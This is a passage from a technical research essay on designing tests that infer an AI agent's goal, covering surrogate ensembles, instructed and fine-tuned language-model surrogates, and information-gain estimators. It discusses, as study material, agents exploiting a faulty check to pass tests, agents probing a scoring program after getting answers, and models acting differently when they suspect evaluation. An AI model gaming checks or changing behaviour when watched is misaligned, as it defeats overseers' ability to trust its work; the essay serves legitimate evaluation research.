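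An ensemble small enough to train in practice can't reliably include rare policies. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found that only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. An experimenter would need about 1,500 seeds, or 1,000 GPU hours for a single goal, to have a 95% chance of seeing a policy that occurs once in 500 runs. The experimenter can instead reserve some probability for choices that no surrogate made, for example by adding one imaginary seed for each option. If all ten real seeds for goal A go left, the estimated probability of going left under goal A becomes 11/12 instead of 1. If all ten seeds for goal B go right, a single test can then favor one goal by at most 11 to 1, and an agent's unusual choice can't rule out the goal it actually has.

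An ensemble of surrogates should vary whatever the experimenter doesn't know about the agent's training and hold the rest fixed. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studies ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more than those that didn't, and two with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Surrogates that all start from one pretrained network will likewise understate how much the agent's behavior could vary, unless the agent started from that network too.

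If an agent's developers chose among several training runs, its surrogates should also go through the same selection. The developers of the peg-inserting robots, for example, trained policies with several random seeds, added random errors to the robots' actions, and kept the policy that succeeded most often.

Hussing and colleagues also made policies trained from different seeds more alike by raising a policy's randomness wherever two Q-value estimates from the same run disagree. This reduced the divergence between seeds about a hundredfold with little loss of reward. A smaller ensemble of surrogates would be enough for an agent trained this way. For any other agent, the method would make the surrogates more like one another but not more like the agent.

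### A probability distribution over policies

Instead of training many separate networks, an experimenter can define the distribution over policies directly. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply Boltzmann's formula to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

They illustrate the difference with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person has taken route A for four days in a row. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality treats each day's choice as independent, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day. The distribution over policies predicts route A, because the four days are evidence about which policy the person has.

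The strength of this effect depends on how the distribution weights policies before accounting for reward. Laidlaw and Dragan chose a weighting that favors nearly deterministic policies. With this weighting, if an agent's only choice in each run is between two equally good routes, the probability that it will take the left one starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.86 after it goes left once and 0.92 after it goes left twice.

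A large environment has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train one network to represent many of them. The network takes the current state and a list of random numbers as input, and each list yields a different policy. Training rewards the network for earning a high reward and for producing diverse policies. In a small grid where an agent carries apples around an obstacle, one of the random numbers came to control which side of the obstacle the agent passed on its way to the tree, and another controlled the side it passed on its way back.

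One such network per goal could replace an ensemble. Laidlaw and Dragan sampled thousands of trajectories from their network and used them to train a second network, which predicts the agent's next action from everything it has done so far. Multiplying the probabilities the second network assigns to each action in a trajectory gives the trajectory's probability averaged over policies. Including the agent's earlier runs in the second network's input would handle repeated tests correctly.

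Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' next actions no better than chance, while the distribution over policies did almost as well as a model trained on human play. The reward was known in these experiments, and they left inferring an unknown reward to future work.

For trained agents, the main weakness of the Boltzmann distribution over policies is that it considers only how much reward a policy earns, not how easily training finds it. Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although neither object appeared in training, so the opposite preference would have earned just as much reward. An ensemble trained with the agent's own algorithm would reproduce this tendency, but the Boltzmann distribution might not.

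### Several plans per goal

A similar problem arises when a planner returns only one of the many plans that would achieve a goal. This affects goal recognition, the field that produced Ramírez and Geffner's plan-cost method, because researchers there test their methods on behavior generated by planners. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, point out that the standard datasets all come from one family of planners and don't include different action sequences for the same goal. A method can therefore score well by recognizing patterns specific to those planners.

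Their solution is a top-k planner, which finds the k best plans for a goal instead of one. They generated five plans for each problem in Ramírez and Geffner's collection, hid some of the actions, and tested a leading recognition method on every version. In one example, the task was to identify which of four towers an agent was building from lettered blocks. With half the actions hidden, the method identified the right tower for only one of the five plans.

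The table shows how often the goals the method named were correct, counting a problem as solved first if the method succeeded on at least one of its five plans, and then only if it succeeded on all five.

| Actions visible | At least one plan of five | All five plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute the decline to planner bias, but any imperfect method would do worse when it had to get all five plans right. A method that succeeded on 85% of each planner's plans would get all five right only 44% of the time. The block example is better evidence that the choice of plan matters, though it is a single case.

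For goal tests in deterministic environments, a top-k planner can substitute for an ensemble and needs no training. But it doesn't assign probabilities to its plans, and several of them may be the same strategy with two unrelated moves swapped. For example, if five plans all go left around an obstacle and differ only in when the agent picks up a key, they don't show how often an agent with that goal would go right.

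## Language models told to pursue a goal

Planners and trained policies both become impractical when the agent writes code, handles email or browses the web. A planner needs a list of states and the effect of every action, and nobody can write such a list for a website. Reinforcement learning needs many runs per goal, and in these settings a single run may involve thousands of words of text and several slow tools.

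The candidate goals are also harder to pin down, because researchers usually describe them in words. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists goals that a highly capable AI agent might end up with. It might follow its written specification, do what its developers intended, try to score well on whatever its training rewarded, or pursue something that merely correlated with reward, such as knowledge or power. It might also weigh two of these goals against each other, or switch between them depending on the situation.

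In August 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, judged that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to act mainly to understand the program that scored their test, rather than to steal the answers. These two aims would lead to different behavior once an agent had the answers. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the investigator Ajeya Cotra said that the agents turned to the scoring program after they got the answers.

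The cheapest surrogate for a goal described in words is a language model instructed to act as if it had that goal.

### From an instruction to a prediction

Suppose a test asks a coding agent to repair a function. One of the automatic checks on the function contains a mistake, so a correct repair fails it. One candidate goal is to do what the user wants, and the other is to pass as many checks as possible. The experimenter gets predictions in five steps:

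1. Write each goal as an instruction, such as "Your only aim is to pass as many checks as possible."
2. Give the instruction to a language model and place the model in the test, with the same task, files and tools as the agent.
3. Run the test many times for each goal, because the model samples its words at random and every run differs.
4. Sort the runs into a few outcomes. Here there are two: the final code either contains a trick to get past the faulty check or it doesn't.
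5. Use the frequency of each outcome as the predicted behavior.

If the model uses the trick in 5 of 50 runs under the user goal and 35 of 50 under the score goal, the predicted probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7, apart from sampling error. With equal priors, the expected information gain is 0.30 bits. Doing 50 runs for each of 20 goals on each of 500 tests takes 500,000 runs but no training.

The fourth step is useful because most of a transcript reflects style. An experimenter with access to a language model's probabilities could skip this step and compare the probability of the agent's whole transcript under each instruction. But if one instruction happens to make the agent's phrasing 1% more likely at each token (a word or piece of a word), a transcript of 1,000 tokens favors that instruction's goal by about 21,000 to 1, whatever the agent did. Sorting runs into outcomes removes this effect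 but loses some information.

A second language model often does the sorting, and it makes mistakes, so the experimenter should use the same sorter on the agent's runs and the surrogate's. If it misses a tenth of the tricks in both, the test is slightly less informative, but the comparison is still fair.

### Instructed and trained models compared

The procedure assumes that a model told to pursue a goal acts like an agent that training has given that goal. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this fairly directly, though for preferences rather than goals. The researchers gave four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters one of two preferences from the Myers-Briggs personality test. "Thinking" means deciding by logic and consistency, and "Feeling" by empathy and personal values.

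Liu and colleagues instilled each preference in two ways: with a short prompt asking the model to decide that way, and with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two given answers. They used 12,159 pairs of answers for the training, then gave the instructed and trained versions the same tasks. In one task, a model had to choose which of two machines to play after seeing one result from the first and three from the second. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

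| Version of the model | Chose the machine it had seen less of |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74.3% |
| Instructed to prefer Thinking | 78.6% |
| Trained to prefer Thinking | 84.2% |
| Trained to prefer Feeling | 31.3% |
| Trained to prefer Feeling, instructed to prefer Thinking | 66.3% |

The Thinking instruction moved the model in the same direction as the training did, but less than half as far. On a 46-item questionnaire that asked about the preferences themselves, instruction had a larger effect than training. Across the three models tested both ways, instructed models chose the Feeling answer 87% to 96% of the time when told to prefer Feeling and 2% to 9% when told to prefer Thinking. Trained models chose it 54% to 83% of the time when trained to prefer Feeling and 30% to 41% when trained to prefer Thinking.

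An experimenter who used the instructed models to predict the trained ones would greatly overestimate how much the questionnaire reveals about a model's preference. For one of the models, the two instructed versions gave the Feeling answer 93.5% and 8.7% of the time, so one answer to a randomly chosen question appears to provide 0.61 bits of information about which preference the model has. The two trained versions gave it 82.6% and 39.1% of the time, so an answer actually provides 0.15 bits. Instruction exaggerated one kind of behavior and understated another, so no single correction would fix the predictions.

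Some of the difference may come from the amount of training. Liu and colleagues stopped when the training loss leveled off, and more training might have moved the questionnaire answers as far as the prompt did. Their models are also small by the standards of 2026. Still, an experimenter rarely knows how strongly training instilled an agent's goal, so the same uncertainty would arise in a real test.

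The instructions also reduced accuracy on a set of school science questions in all six combinations of model and instruction, by up to 5.65 percentage points, whereas training never changed it by as much as one point. Part of the difference between a surrogate and an agent may therefore be a loss of skill caused by the instruction.

### Habits that survive an instruction

The last row of the table shows how an earlier preference can persist. The model trained to prefer Feeling and then told to prefer Thinking chose the less familiar machine 66.3% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the unchanged model under the same instruction. Liu and colleagues made 138 such comparisons. In 73.9% of them, the trained model still differed from the unchanged model in the same direction despite the opposing instruction. This standard is lenient because it counts any remaining difference, however small. In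 the other cases, the instruction completely overrode the trained preference. In a set of lottery choices, for example, the Feeling-trained model took the riskier option 69.7% of the time without an instruction and 24.4% with the Thinking instruction, compared with 54.5% for the unchanged model.

These results suggest that using the agent as its own surrogate is risky. An agent told to pursue each candidate goal in turn has the right level of skill, but its real goal may affect every prediction. If it does, the candidate goals will appear more alike than they are, and the experimenter may discard good tests.

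The model from which developers trained the agent doesn't have that problem, but it may lack associations that the agent acquired later. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) examines models in which fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) had linked one behavior to an unrelated one. In one test, the researchers told a model that it loved owls, then asked about its favorite tree. They tried three wordings of the instruction for each of three pairs of behaviors and collected 100 responses per wording. Every wording brought out the linked behavior in the fine-tuned models, and none ever did in models without that training. An experimenter who instructed a model without the fine-tuning would give the linked behavior a probability of zero, and would be wrong about an agent that had the link.

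Refusals are another trained habit. Suppose developers have trained a model not to cheat on automatic checks. When told to maximize its score, it uses the trick in the repair test only 30% of the time, while an agent that had that goal would use it 70% of the time. The test's apparent information gain falls from 0.30 to 0.05 bits, so the experimenter will probably pick another test. Models are most likely to refuse to pursue the goals that developers worry about most, so this error tends to make experimenters overlook the tests that matter most.

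### Acting a part

*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) argues that a model told to act depressed or paranoid produces a caricature, interrupted by refusals and reminders that it is an AI. Milano and Marocco instead trained two open models to pick the depressed or paranoid response to everyday situations, such as a neighbor looking at the house, using 1,000 examples for each condition. Although the models learned to output only the number of the chosen response, the training also changed how they completed open-ended sentences such as "People are", making negative and threatening words more likely.

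Milano and Marocco avoid refusals in their measurements by reading only the model's probabilities for the permitted answers and rescaling them to add up to 1. An experimenter could do the same with an instructed surrogate in a multiple-choice test, but that would be a mistake if the real agent sometimes refuses, because refusing is then part of the behavior to predict.

Caricature does more harm than refusal when the experimenter interprets the results. Suppose the model told to maximize its score plays a single-minded cheater and uses the trick in 98% of runs, while a real agent with that goal uses it in half of them. If the agent being tested uses the trick in five of ten runs, the caricature's prediction makes the evidence favor the user goal by about 2,000 to 1, because an agent that cheats 98% of the time would almost never make five honest repairs in ten runs. With accurate predictions,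 the same evidence favors the score goal by about 165 to 1.

The instructed model may also recognize that someone is testing it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the preferences of their grader, the automatic process that scores their work in training. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe them, or might take the statement for a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. They show transcripts in which this happened. One model sided with users because it expected graders to reward this, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. Højmark and colleagues selected these transcripts by hand, so the examples don't show how common the behavior is.

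An experimenter who tells a model to please its grader can thus end up observing a model that tries to please the experimenter. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) similarly ask whether a model told to play a deceptive character intends to deceive or only follows an instruction within a fiction, and they think the answer is unclear. The motive matters for predicting behavior only where it changes what the model does, and Smith and colleagues recommend looking for such changes by placing a model in closely related situations.

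In the repair test, the experimenter could announce that the faulty check no longer counts toward the score. A model that pursues the score then has no reason to use the trick, but a model that is playing a cheater may well keep using it. If the instructed model keeps using it, the predictions drawn from its behavior for the original test are suspect too.

### Several wordings for one goal

Even without these problems, the predicted frequency depends on how the experimenter phrases the instruction. *Behavioral Couplings* found that the strength of the linked behavior varied with the wording. Wording affects an instructed model much as the random seed affects a trained one, and the remedy is similar. The experimenter can write several instructions for each goal and average the predictions. If three versions of the score instruction lead to the trick in 40%, 70% and 85% of runs, the prediction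 is 65%, and a single version could have been off by as much as 25 points.

Averaging is appropriate when the versions mean the same thing. Kokotajlo notes that written goals leave room for interpretation. For example, "Always be honest" may or may not rule out white lies and misleading but true statements. An agent that never misleads anyone and an agent that only avoids literal falsehoods will act differently in many tests, so the experimenter should list them as two candidate goals. Averaging them would predict the behavior of an agent that is sometimes strict and sometimes lax, which may not match the real agent.

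### Fine-tuning a model for each goal

A fine-tuned surrogate doesn't need an instruction in its prompt, so it is less likely to role-play. Experimenters can also use fine-tuned surrogates to check whether a proposed test works. Researchers call these surrogates model organisms when they train them to have a known trait.

Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Their test changes a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In an early version, the documents described a single authority's coding preferences, for example building lists with a compact expression instead of a loop. The researchers then measured how far the model's code shifted toward those preferences. The code shifted about as much whichever authority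 the documents described, so the test failed to identify any model's goal.

The models explained why in their written reasoning. After reading that European law favored the compact form, the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership must agree with the law. The revised test gives two authorities opposite preferences, and each of the three models then followed the authority it had been trained to please. Someone predicting the results from the three goals alone would probably have found both versions sensible. But how a model acts on a goal such as "please the leadership" depends on its beliefs about what the leadership wants, and the surrogate's beliefs can differ from those the experimenter assumed.

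Fine-tuned surrogates can go wrong in their own ways:

- The model may learn a reflex instead of a goal. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. It probably has no aim concerning Alice's beliefs, so it wouldn't try another way of misleading her if the first one failed. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves much the same doubt about a model's motives as a prompt does.
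- The trained behavior may spread too little or too much. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes models trained to admit factual errors, in the hope that they would also admit to hidden objectives. With a prompt during training that told the model to admit errors, the habit spread less. With a prompt describing a person of uncompromising honesty, it spread further in two of four tasks.
- The model may lose ability. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares pairs of models that show a target behavior equally often but differ widely in how well they can still hold a conversation, because of the training method.

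Fine-tuning seems to change a model more deeply than prompting does. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) created six specialized versions of a model by each method and compared their internal representations. The fine-tuned versions were 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than the prompted ones. However, this doesn't show that a fine-tuned model behaves more like an agent with the goal than a prompted one does.

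Fine-tuning a surrogate for each goal should take much less computing than running the surrogates. Liu and colleagues recorded about 98 GPU-hours of training for at least eight models, including pilot runs and failures, which is at most about 12 hours per model. At that rate, 20 goals would take 240 GPU-hours. The 500,000 runs would take over 8,000 GPU-hours if each lasted a minute on one GPU, and surrogates that are instructed instead of fine-tuned need just as many runs. Both figures would be higher for larger models.

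Producing the training data is harder, since it takes thousands of examples of each goal in action. The obvious way to get them is to instruct a language model to pursue the goal, then delete the instruction from the examples. A model trained on these examples has no instruction in its prompt, but it still reproduces any caricature in them.

### Agent models written by a language model

Another way to avoid the model's habits is to have it describe the situation and leave the acting to a planner. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, do this for short stories about agents in grid worlds, told in words and pictures:

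1. The language model turns the description into a small program that lists the objects, the possible actions and their effects.
2. It writes a second specification of the agent, including its possible goals, what it can see and what its actions cost.
3. It translates the pictures into states of the program, one grid square at a time.
4. A planner estimates the value of each action under each goal, and a Boltzmann rule turns the values into action probabilities.
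5. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after the observed actions.

If the program doesn't run, the language model writes another. Ying and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively light model, and compared the results with people's judgments on 235 scenes. Their method agreed with people much more closely than most of the alternatives did. OpenAI's larger o3 model was inconsistent across kinds of scene when it answered directly. To find the source of their method's advantage, they had Gemini write the same programs but then judge the goals itself. Agreement fell significantly, so the explicit planning and use of Bayes' rule contributed to the advantage.

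For 500 tests and 20 goals, choosing tests with this approach takes about 500 programs, plus the failed attempts, and 10,000 planning problems, but no long runs of a language model. A planner's behavior also isn't affected by trained refusals or awareness of being watched.

But checking that a program runs doesn't show that its rules are right. In one set of mazes, Ying and colleagues varied only whether a key opened one door of its color, every door of its color, or a door of another color. A language model that got this rule wrong could still write a program that runs, and the planner would then use the wrong rule to predict the route for every goal. Ying and colleagues also measured success by agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about an agent's goal.

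The larger obstacle is that tests of coding or web agents don't reduce to a grid. A language model could still write a simplified version of the repair test with two actions, using the trick or repairing the function correctly. If the score goal gives a reward of 1 for the trick and 0 for the correct repair, a Boltzmann agent uses the trick 73% of the time with a beta of 1 and 99% of the time with a beta of 5. The prediction then depends almost entirely on numbers that the language model or the experimenter made up, whereas a model instructed to pursue the goal at least has to find the trick in the actual files.

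### Asking for the prediction directly

The remaining option is to ask a language model what an agent with a given goal would do, without running the agent. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's predictions in this way to choose questions by expected information gain. One of its tasks is 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden animal, celebrity or object by asking yes-or-no questions. The hidden item corresponds to the candidate goal, the question to the test and the answer to the outcome.

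In each turn, the language model proposes a set of possible items and a set of questions. For each item and question, the method reads the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" from its output instead of sampling many replies. It then computes each question's information gain, asks the question with the highest gain, and removes the items that the reply makes too unlikely. Choudhury and colleagues compared this method with several variations, each on 100 hidden items per category. The table gives the success rates for GPT-4o.

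| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly for a good question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Highest pooled entropy | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full gain, but the model revised its own beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full gain, predicting the item from the answer | 70% | 55% | 26% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Here too, choosing by pooled entropy alone saved no computation and only made the choices worse.

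In the third row's version, the experimenters put the earlier questions and answers in the prompt and let the model suggest items that fit. It often suggested items that contradicted the answers, and it became too confident too soon. Someone with a short list of candidate goals can avoid this by asking the language model only to predict behavior under each goal and applying Bayes' rule separately. Keeping every goal in the calculation is also safer than removing unlikely candidates, as BED-LLM does, because one bad prediction could permanently remove the true goal.

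The fourth row reverses the order of prediction. The model first predicts an answer to the question, then guesses the item from that answer. A consistent reasoner would get the same result in either order, but language models aren't consistent in this sense. Choudhury and colleagues advise having the model supply probabilities for whichever is simpler, the hidden quantity or the outcome. In 20 Questions the answers are simpler, but in a goal test with two candidates and a long transcript, the goals are simpler. By their advice, the experimenter would then show the model the transcript and ask which goal it reveals. If the experimenter sorts transcripts into a few outcomes, the outcomes are simple again, and the model can predict behavior from goals as before.

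For 20 goals and 500 tests, direct prediction takes 10,000 calls, a fiftieth of the number of runs, and each call is much shorter than a run. But it is also the least tested option for agents. The questioner and the answerer are both likely to know whether a celebrity is European, but nobody knows in advance how an agent with a certain goal will behave over a hundred steps with real tools. A model asked to guess may just repeat common opinions about such agents. However, Choudhury and colleagues found that BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different language model gave the answers, so direct prediction may still work when the predictor differs moderately from the agent.

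The table compares the four kinds of surrogate for 20 goals and 500 tests, with 50 runs per prediction where runs are necessary.

| Surrogate | Work to make the predictions | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed model | 500,000 runs | Refusals, caricature, awareness of the test, dependence on wording |
| Model fine-tuned for each goal | 20 fine-tunings and 500,000 runs | Reflexes instead of goals, lost ability, flawed training examples |
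| Agent model written by a language model | 500 programs and 10,000 planning problems | Wrong rules in a working program, invented rewards, too few possible actions |
| Direct prediction | 10,000 short calls | Common opinions about agents, unforeseen obstacles in a long run |

An experimenter can use direct predictions to narrow 500 tests down to 20 and then run instructed models on those, which takes 20,000 runs instead of 500,000. The runs would expose a test like the early one by Højmark and colleagues, which seemed good in theory but didn't distinguish the goals. The experimenter would still miss a good test if the direct predictions scored it too low.

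## Estimating information gain from a limited number of rollouts

Even with good surrogates, an experimenter can rarely calculate a test's score exactly, because there are too many trajectories to sum over. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues used a grid with only 36 squares, but with five actions and runs of up to 15 steps, it allows about 30 billion action sequences. The experimenter instead runs the surrogates a limited number of times and estimates the score from those rollouts.

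### Nested Monte Carlo

The standard method is nested Monte Carlo. A Monte Carlo method estimates an average from random samples, and this one is nested because each sample requires a second average. Bajgar and colleagues describe a version for inferring reward functions. For a list of goals, it works as follows:

1. Draw a goal at random, using the current probabilities of the goals.
2. Run that goal's surrogate in the test and record the trajectory.
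3. Multiply together the probabilities that the surrogate gave to the actions it took. The product is the trajectory's probability under its own goal.
4. Compute the same product for every candidate goal, using the action probabilities of that goal's surrogate along the recorded trajectory. Average the products, weighting each by the probability of its goal, to get the trajectory's pooled probability.
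5. Divide the probability from step 3 by the pooled probability and take the base-2 logarithm.
6. Repeat the first five steps many times and average the logarithms.

The result estimates the expected information gain in bits. Step 4 needs every goal's surrogate but no further rollouts, because the experimenter can calculate the probability that each surrogate would take the actions another surrogate took.

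Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, and a rollout for goal A has three actions. A's surrogate gives these actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a product of 0.648. B's surrogate gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, for a product of 0.09. The pooled probability is the average of the two products, 0.369, so this rollout contributes log₂(0.648/0.369), or 0.81 bits, to the estimate. A rollout contributes a negative amount if its actions happen to be more probable under the other goal's surrogate.

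The environment's transition probabilities cancel here, as they do in Bayes' rule, because they multiply both the trajectory's probability under the goal that generated it and its pooled probability. The experimenter therefore needs a simulator to run the test but doesn't need to know these probabilities.

### A short list of goals with known action probabilities

With 20 candidate goals, the average in step 4 is an exact sum of 20 terms, so the estimate is right on average. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rollouts.

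The coin test shows how large the error can be. A rollout in which the coin-goal surrogate gets the coin contributes 0.71 bits, and one in which it misses contributes −2.17 bits. For the right-end surrogate, a miss contributes 0.83 bits and getting the coin contributes −1.46 bits. These contributions average to the true gain of 0.397 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.89 bits. Forty rollouts give a standard error of 0.14 bits, 320 give 0.05, and about 8,000 give 0.01. This test doesn't need sampling, because it has two outcomes with known probabilities, but errors of this size are realistic in tests that do. Forty rollouts per test wouldn't reliably show that a test that yields 0.4 bits is better than one that yields 0.3.

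### Continuous rewards and unknown policies

Step 4 is harder without a short list of candidate goals. If the goal is to avoid mud and the penalty for mud could be anything from 0 to 100, the pooled probability is an average over infinitely many reward functions, and the experimenter can only sample some of them. The same problem arises with a short list when each goal could lead to many policies, as with surrogates trained from different seeds.

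Estimating the pooled probability makes the score too high on average. Suppose a trajectory's true pooled probability is 0.10, and the experimenter's estimate is 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half. The estimates average 0.10, but their base-2 logarithms average −3.53, while the logarithm of 0.10 is −3.32. The score subtracts this logarithm, so on average it is 0.21 bits too high. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that some bias is inevitable whenever a curved function such as the logarithm is applied to an estimated average.

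They also show how quickly the error shrinks. If the experimenter uses N rollouts and samples M reward functions for each rollout's average, the mean squared error falls in proportion to

1/N + 1/M²

More rollouts reduce only the first term, so with a fixed M the estimate converges to a wrong value. With a large budget, it is best to increase N in proportion to the square of M. Halving the error then takes eight times as many samples, compared with four times for ordinary sampling.

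The best split of a small budget is more even than the rule for large budgets suggests. On a simple problem with a known answer, Rainforth and colleagues got the best results from 1,000 samples with about 32 rollouts of 32 samples each, whereas the rule suggests about 100 rollouts of 10. With ten million samples, the best split was about 16,000 rollouts of 630 samples each, still more even than the rule suggests.

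The bias also varies between tests, which can change their ranking. The review *Optimal experimental design* illustrates this with a problem whose exact information gains are known. Nested Monte Carlo overestimated the gain for some designs so much more than for others that the design with the highest estimate wasn't the best. The bias was largest for designs whose data would determine the unknown quantities most precisely.

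An experimenter can avoid the slower convergence by choosing a test with few outcomes whose probabilities are easy to compute, such as a single choice between left and right. The experimenter samples N reward functions, computes the probability of going left under each, and puts these probabilities into the ordinary entropy formula. Rainforth and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks at the ordinary rate. This takes only N policies, because the experimenter doesn't need a separate sample of reward functions for each rollout.

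When several reward functions count as one goal, the experimenter has to multiply the action probabilities along the trajectory under each reward function and then average the products, as with policies trained from different seeds. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) group sampled reward functions by what they imply about a learned policy's mistakes, and average the action probabilities within a group at each step. If half the reward functions in a group make the agent go left at two forks and the other half make it go right at both, averaging at each step gives two left turns a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2.

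### Reusing policies

Plain nested Monte Carlo draws fresh reward functions for every rollout. With 1,000 rollouts and 32 reward functions in each average, estimating the information gain of a single test takes 33,000 reward functions and a policy for each.

The experimenter can instead draw one set of reward functions and use it for every rollout. *Optimal experimental design* traces this idea to a 2013 paper by Huan and Marzouk, who worked on problems where each new value of the unknown required a long computation, but checking another outcome against it took little. Similarly, finding a policy takes a lot of computation, but reading its action probabilities takes little. Bajgar and colleagues used 20 reward functions with two rollouts each, so scoring a test took 20 policies and 40 rollouts.

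Reusing the set of reward functions changes the direction of the bias. The average now includes the reward function that produced the rollout, which usually gives that rollout a high probability, so the pooled probability tends to be too high and the score too low. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, prove that the score is too low on average when each rollout has its own sample of other parameter values, and call the method contrastive. *Optimal experimental design* gives the same result for a reused set.

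Suppose a trajectory has a probability of 0.6 under its own reward function and of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 under three others. Leaving out its own reward function gives an average probability of 0.067, and the trajectory contributes 3.17 bits. Including it gives an average of 0.2 and a contribution of 1.58 bits. Over many rollouts, the true gain lies between the average of the lower contributions and the average of the higher ones. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) uses such a pair of bounds for sequences of experiments. It chooses designs by the lower bound and computes the upper bound to check that the lower one is accurate. A wide gap between the bounds means the experimenter needs to sample more reward functions. If one test's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the first test is more informative, apart from sampling error.

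The contrastive estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of reward functions in the average, which is 4.3 bits for 20. This matters only when a test could reveal more than that. The estimate that leaves out the trajectory's own reward function has no such limit, but it can fail when none of the sampled reward functions could plausibly have produced the trajectory. As Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto (2018) point out in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains*, a computer may then round the average to zero and be unable to take its logarithm. This is more likely with surrogates that act almost deterministically.

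Goda and colleagues also give a way to remove the upward bias in stages:

1. Estimate the score from many rollouts, using only a few reward functions in each average, perhaps four.
2. For a smaller number of rollouts, draw eight reward functions each. Compute the score with all eight, then with each half separately, and record how far the score with eight differs from the mean of the two scores with four.
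3. Add the average difference to the first estimate.
4. Continue with 16, 32 and so on, using fewer rollouts each time.

If the two halves give pooled probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, all eight together give 0.10, and the correction is −0.21 bits. The corrections are never positive, because each doubling removes some of the upward bias. Both sides of each comparison use the same reward functions, so the differences become small and vary little, and a few rollouts are enough at the stages where each one needs many reward functions. Goda and colleagues prove that halving the error takes only four times as much computation, provided that trajectories aren't too often far more probable under their own reward function than on average. Their method needed considerably less computation than nested Monte Carlo in a simple test case and in a model of how the body processes a drug.

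### Counting outcomes

With some surrogates, the experimenter can observe outcomes but can't compute how likely they were. This happens when a language model works with tools and a second model sorts its transcripts into outcomes. Statisticians call such a surrogate an implicit model. The experimenter can train a neural network to estimate the information gain from samples or, more simply, count how often each outcome occurs under each goal and treat the frequencies as probabilities.

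Estimating information gain by counting outcomes in a few rollouts can make a worthless test look informative. A small sample misses some of the possible outcomes, so its entropy is too low, and the shortfall is larger for smaller samples. *Information-theoretic analysis of realistic odor plumes*, a study of what smells reveal about location, explains that the entropy within each category (here, each candidate goal) is estimated from fewer samples than the pooled entropy, so it falls further below its true value. The information gain is the pooled entropy minus the within-category entropy, so the estimate comes out too high.

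Suppose two goals predict exactly the same behavior, so the true gain is zero, and the experimenter runs each surrogate ten times. With s outcome classes and n rollouts, counting underestimates entropy by about (s − 1)/(2n) nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. The pooled entropy comes from 20 rollouts and is too low by (s − 1)/40 nats. The entropy for each goal comes from ten and is too low by (s − 1)/20 nats. The estimated gain is therefore too high by (s − 1)/40 nats. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves the general formula for r goals:

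bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) nats

where n counts all the rollouts together.

With two outcome classes, the bias is 0.025 nats, or about 0.04 bits. With 50 classes, the formula gives about 1.8 bits, which is impossible because a test of two goals can't yield more than 1 bit. The formula fails here because it is an approximation for samples that are large compared with the number of classes. If both goals make all 50 classes equally likely, the true gain is zero, but the estimate averages 0.82 bits. Twenty rollouts rarely share a class, so most classes that occur contain rollouts from only one goal and seem to be typical of it.

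The table gives the bias for different numbers of classes, assuming that both goals make every class equally likely.

| Outcome classes | Formula, 10 rollouts per goal | Actual average, 10 rollouts per goal | Formula, 100 rollouts per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.004 bits |
| 4 | 0.11 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 10 | 0.32 bits | 0.39 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 50 | 1.77 bits | 0.82 bits | 0.18 bits |

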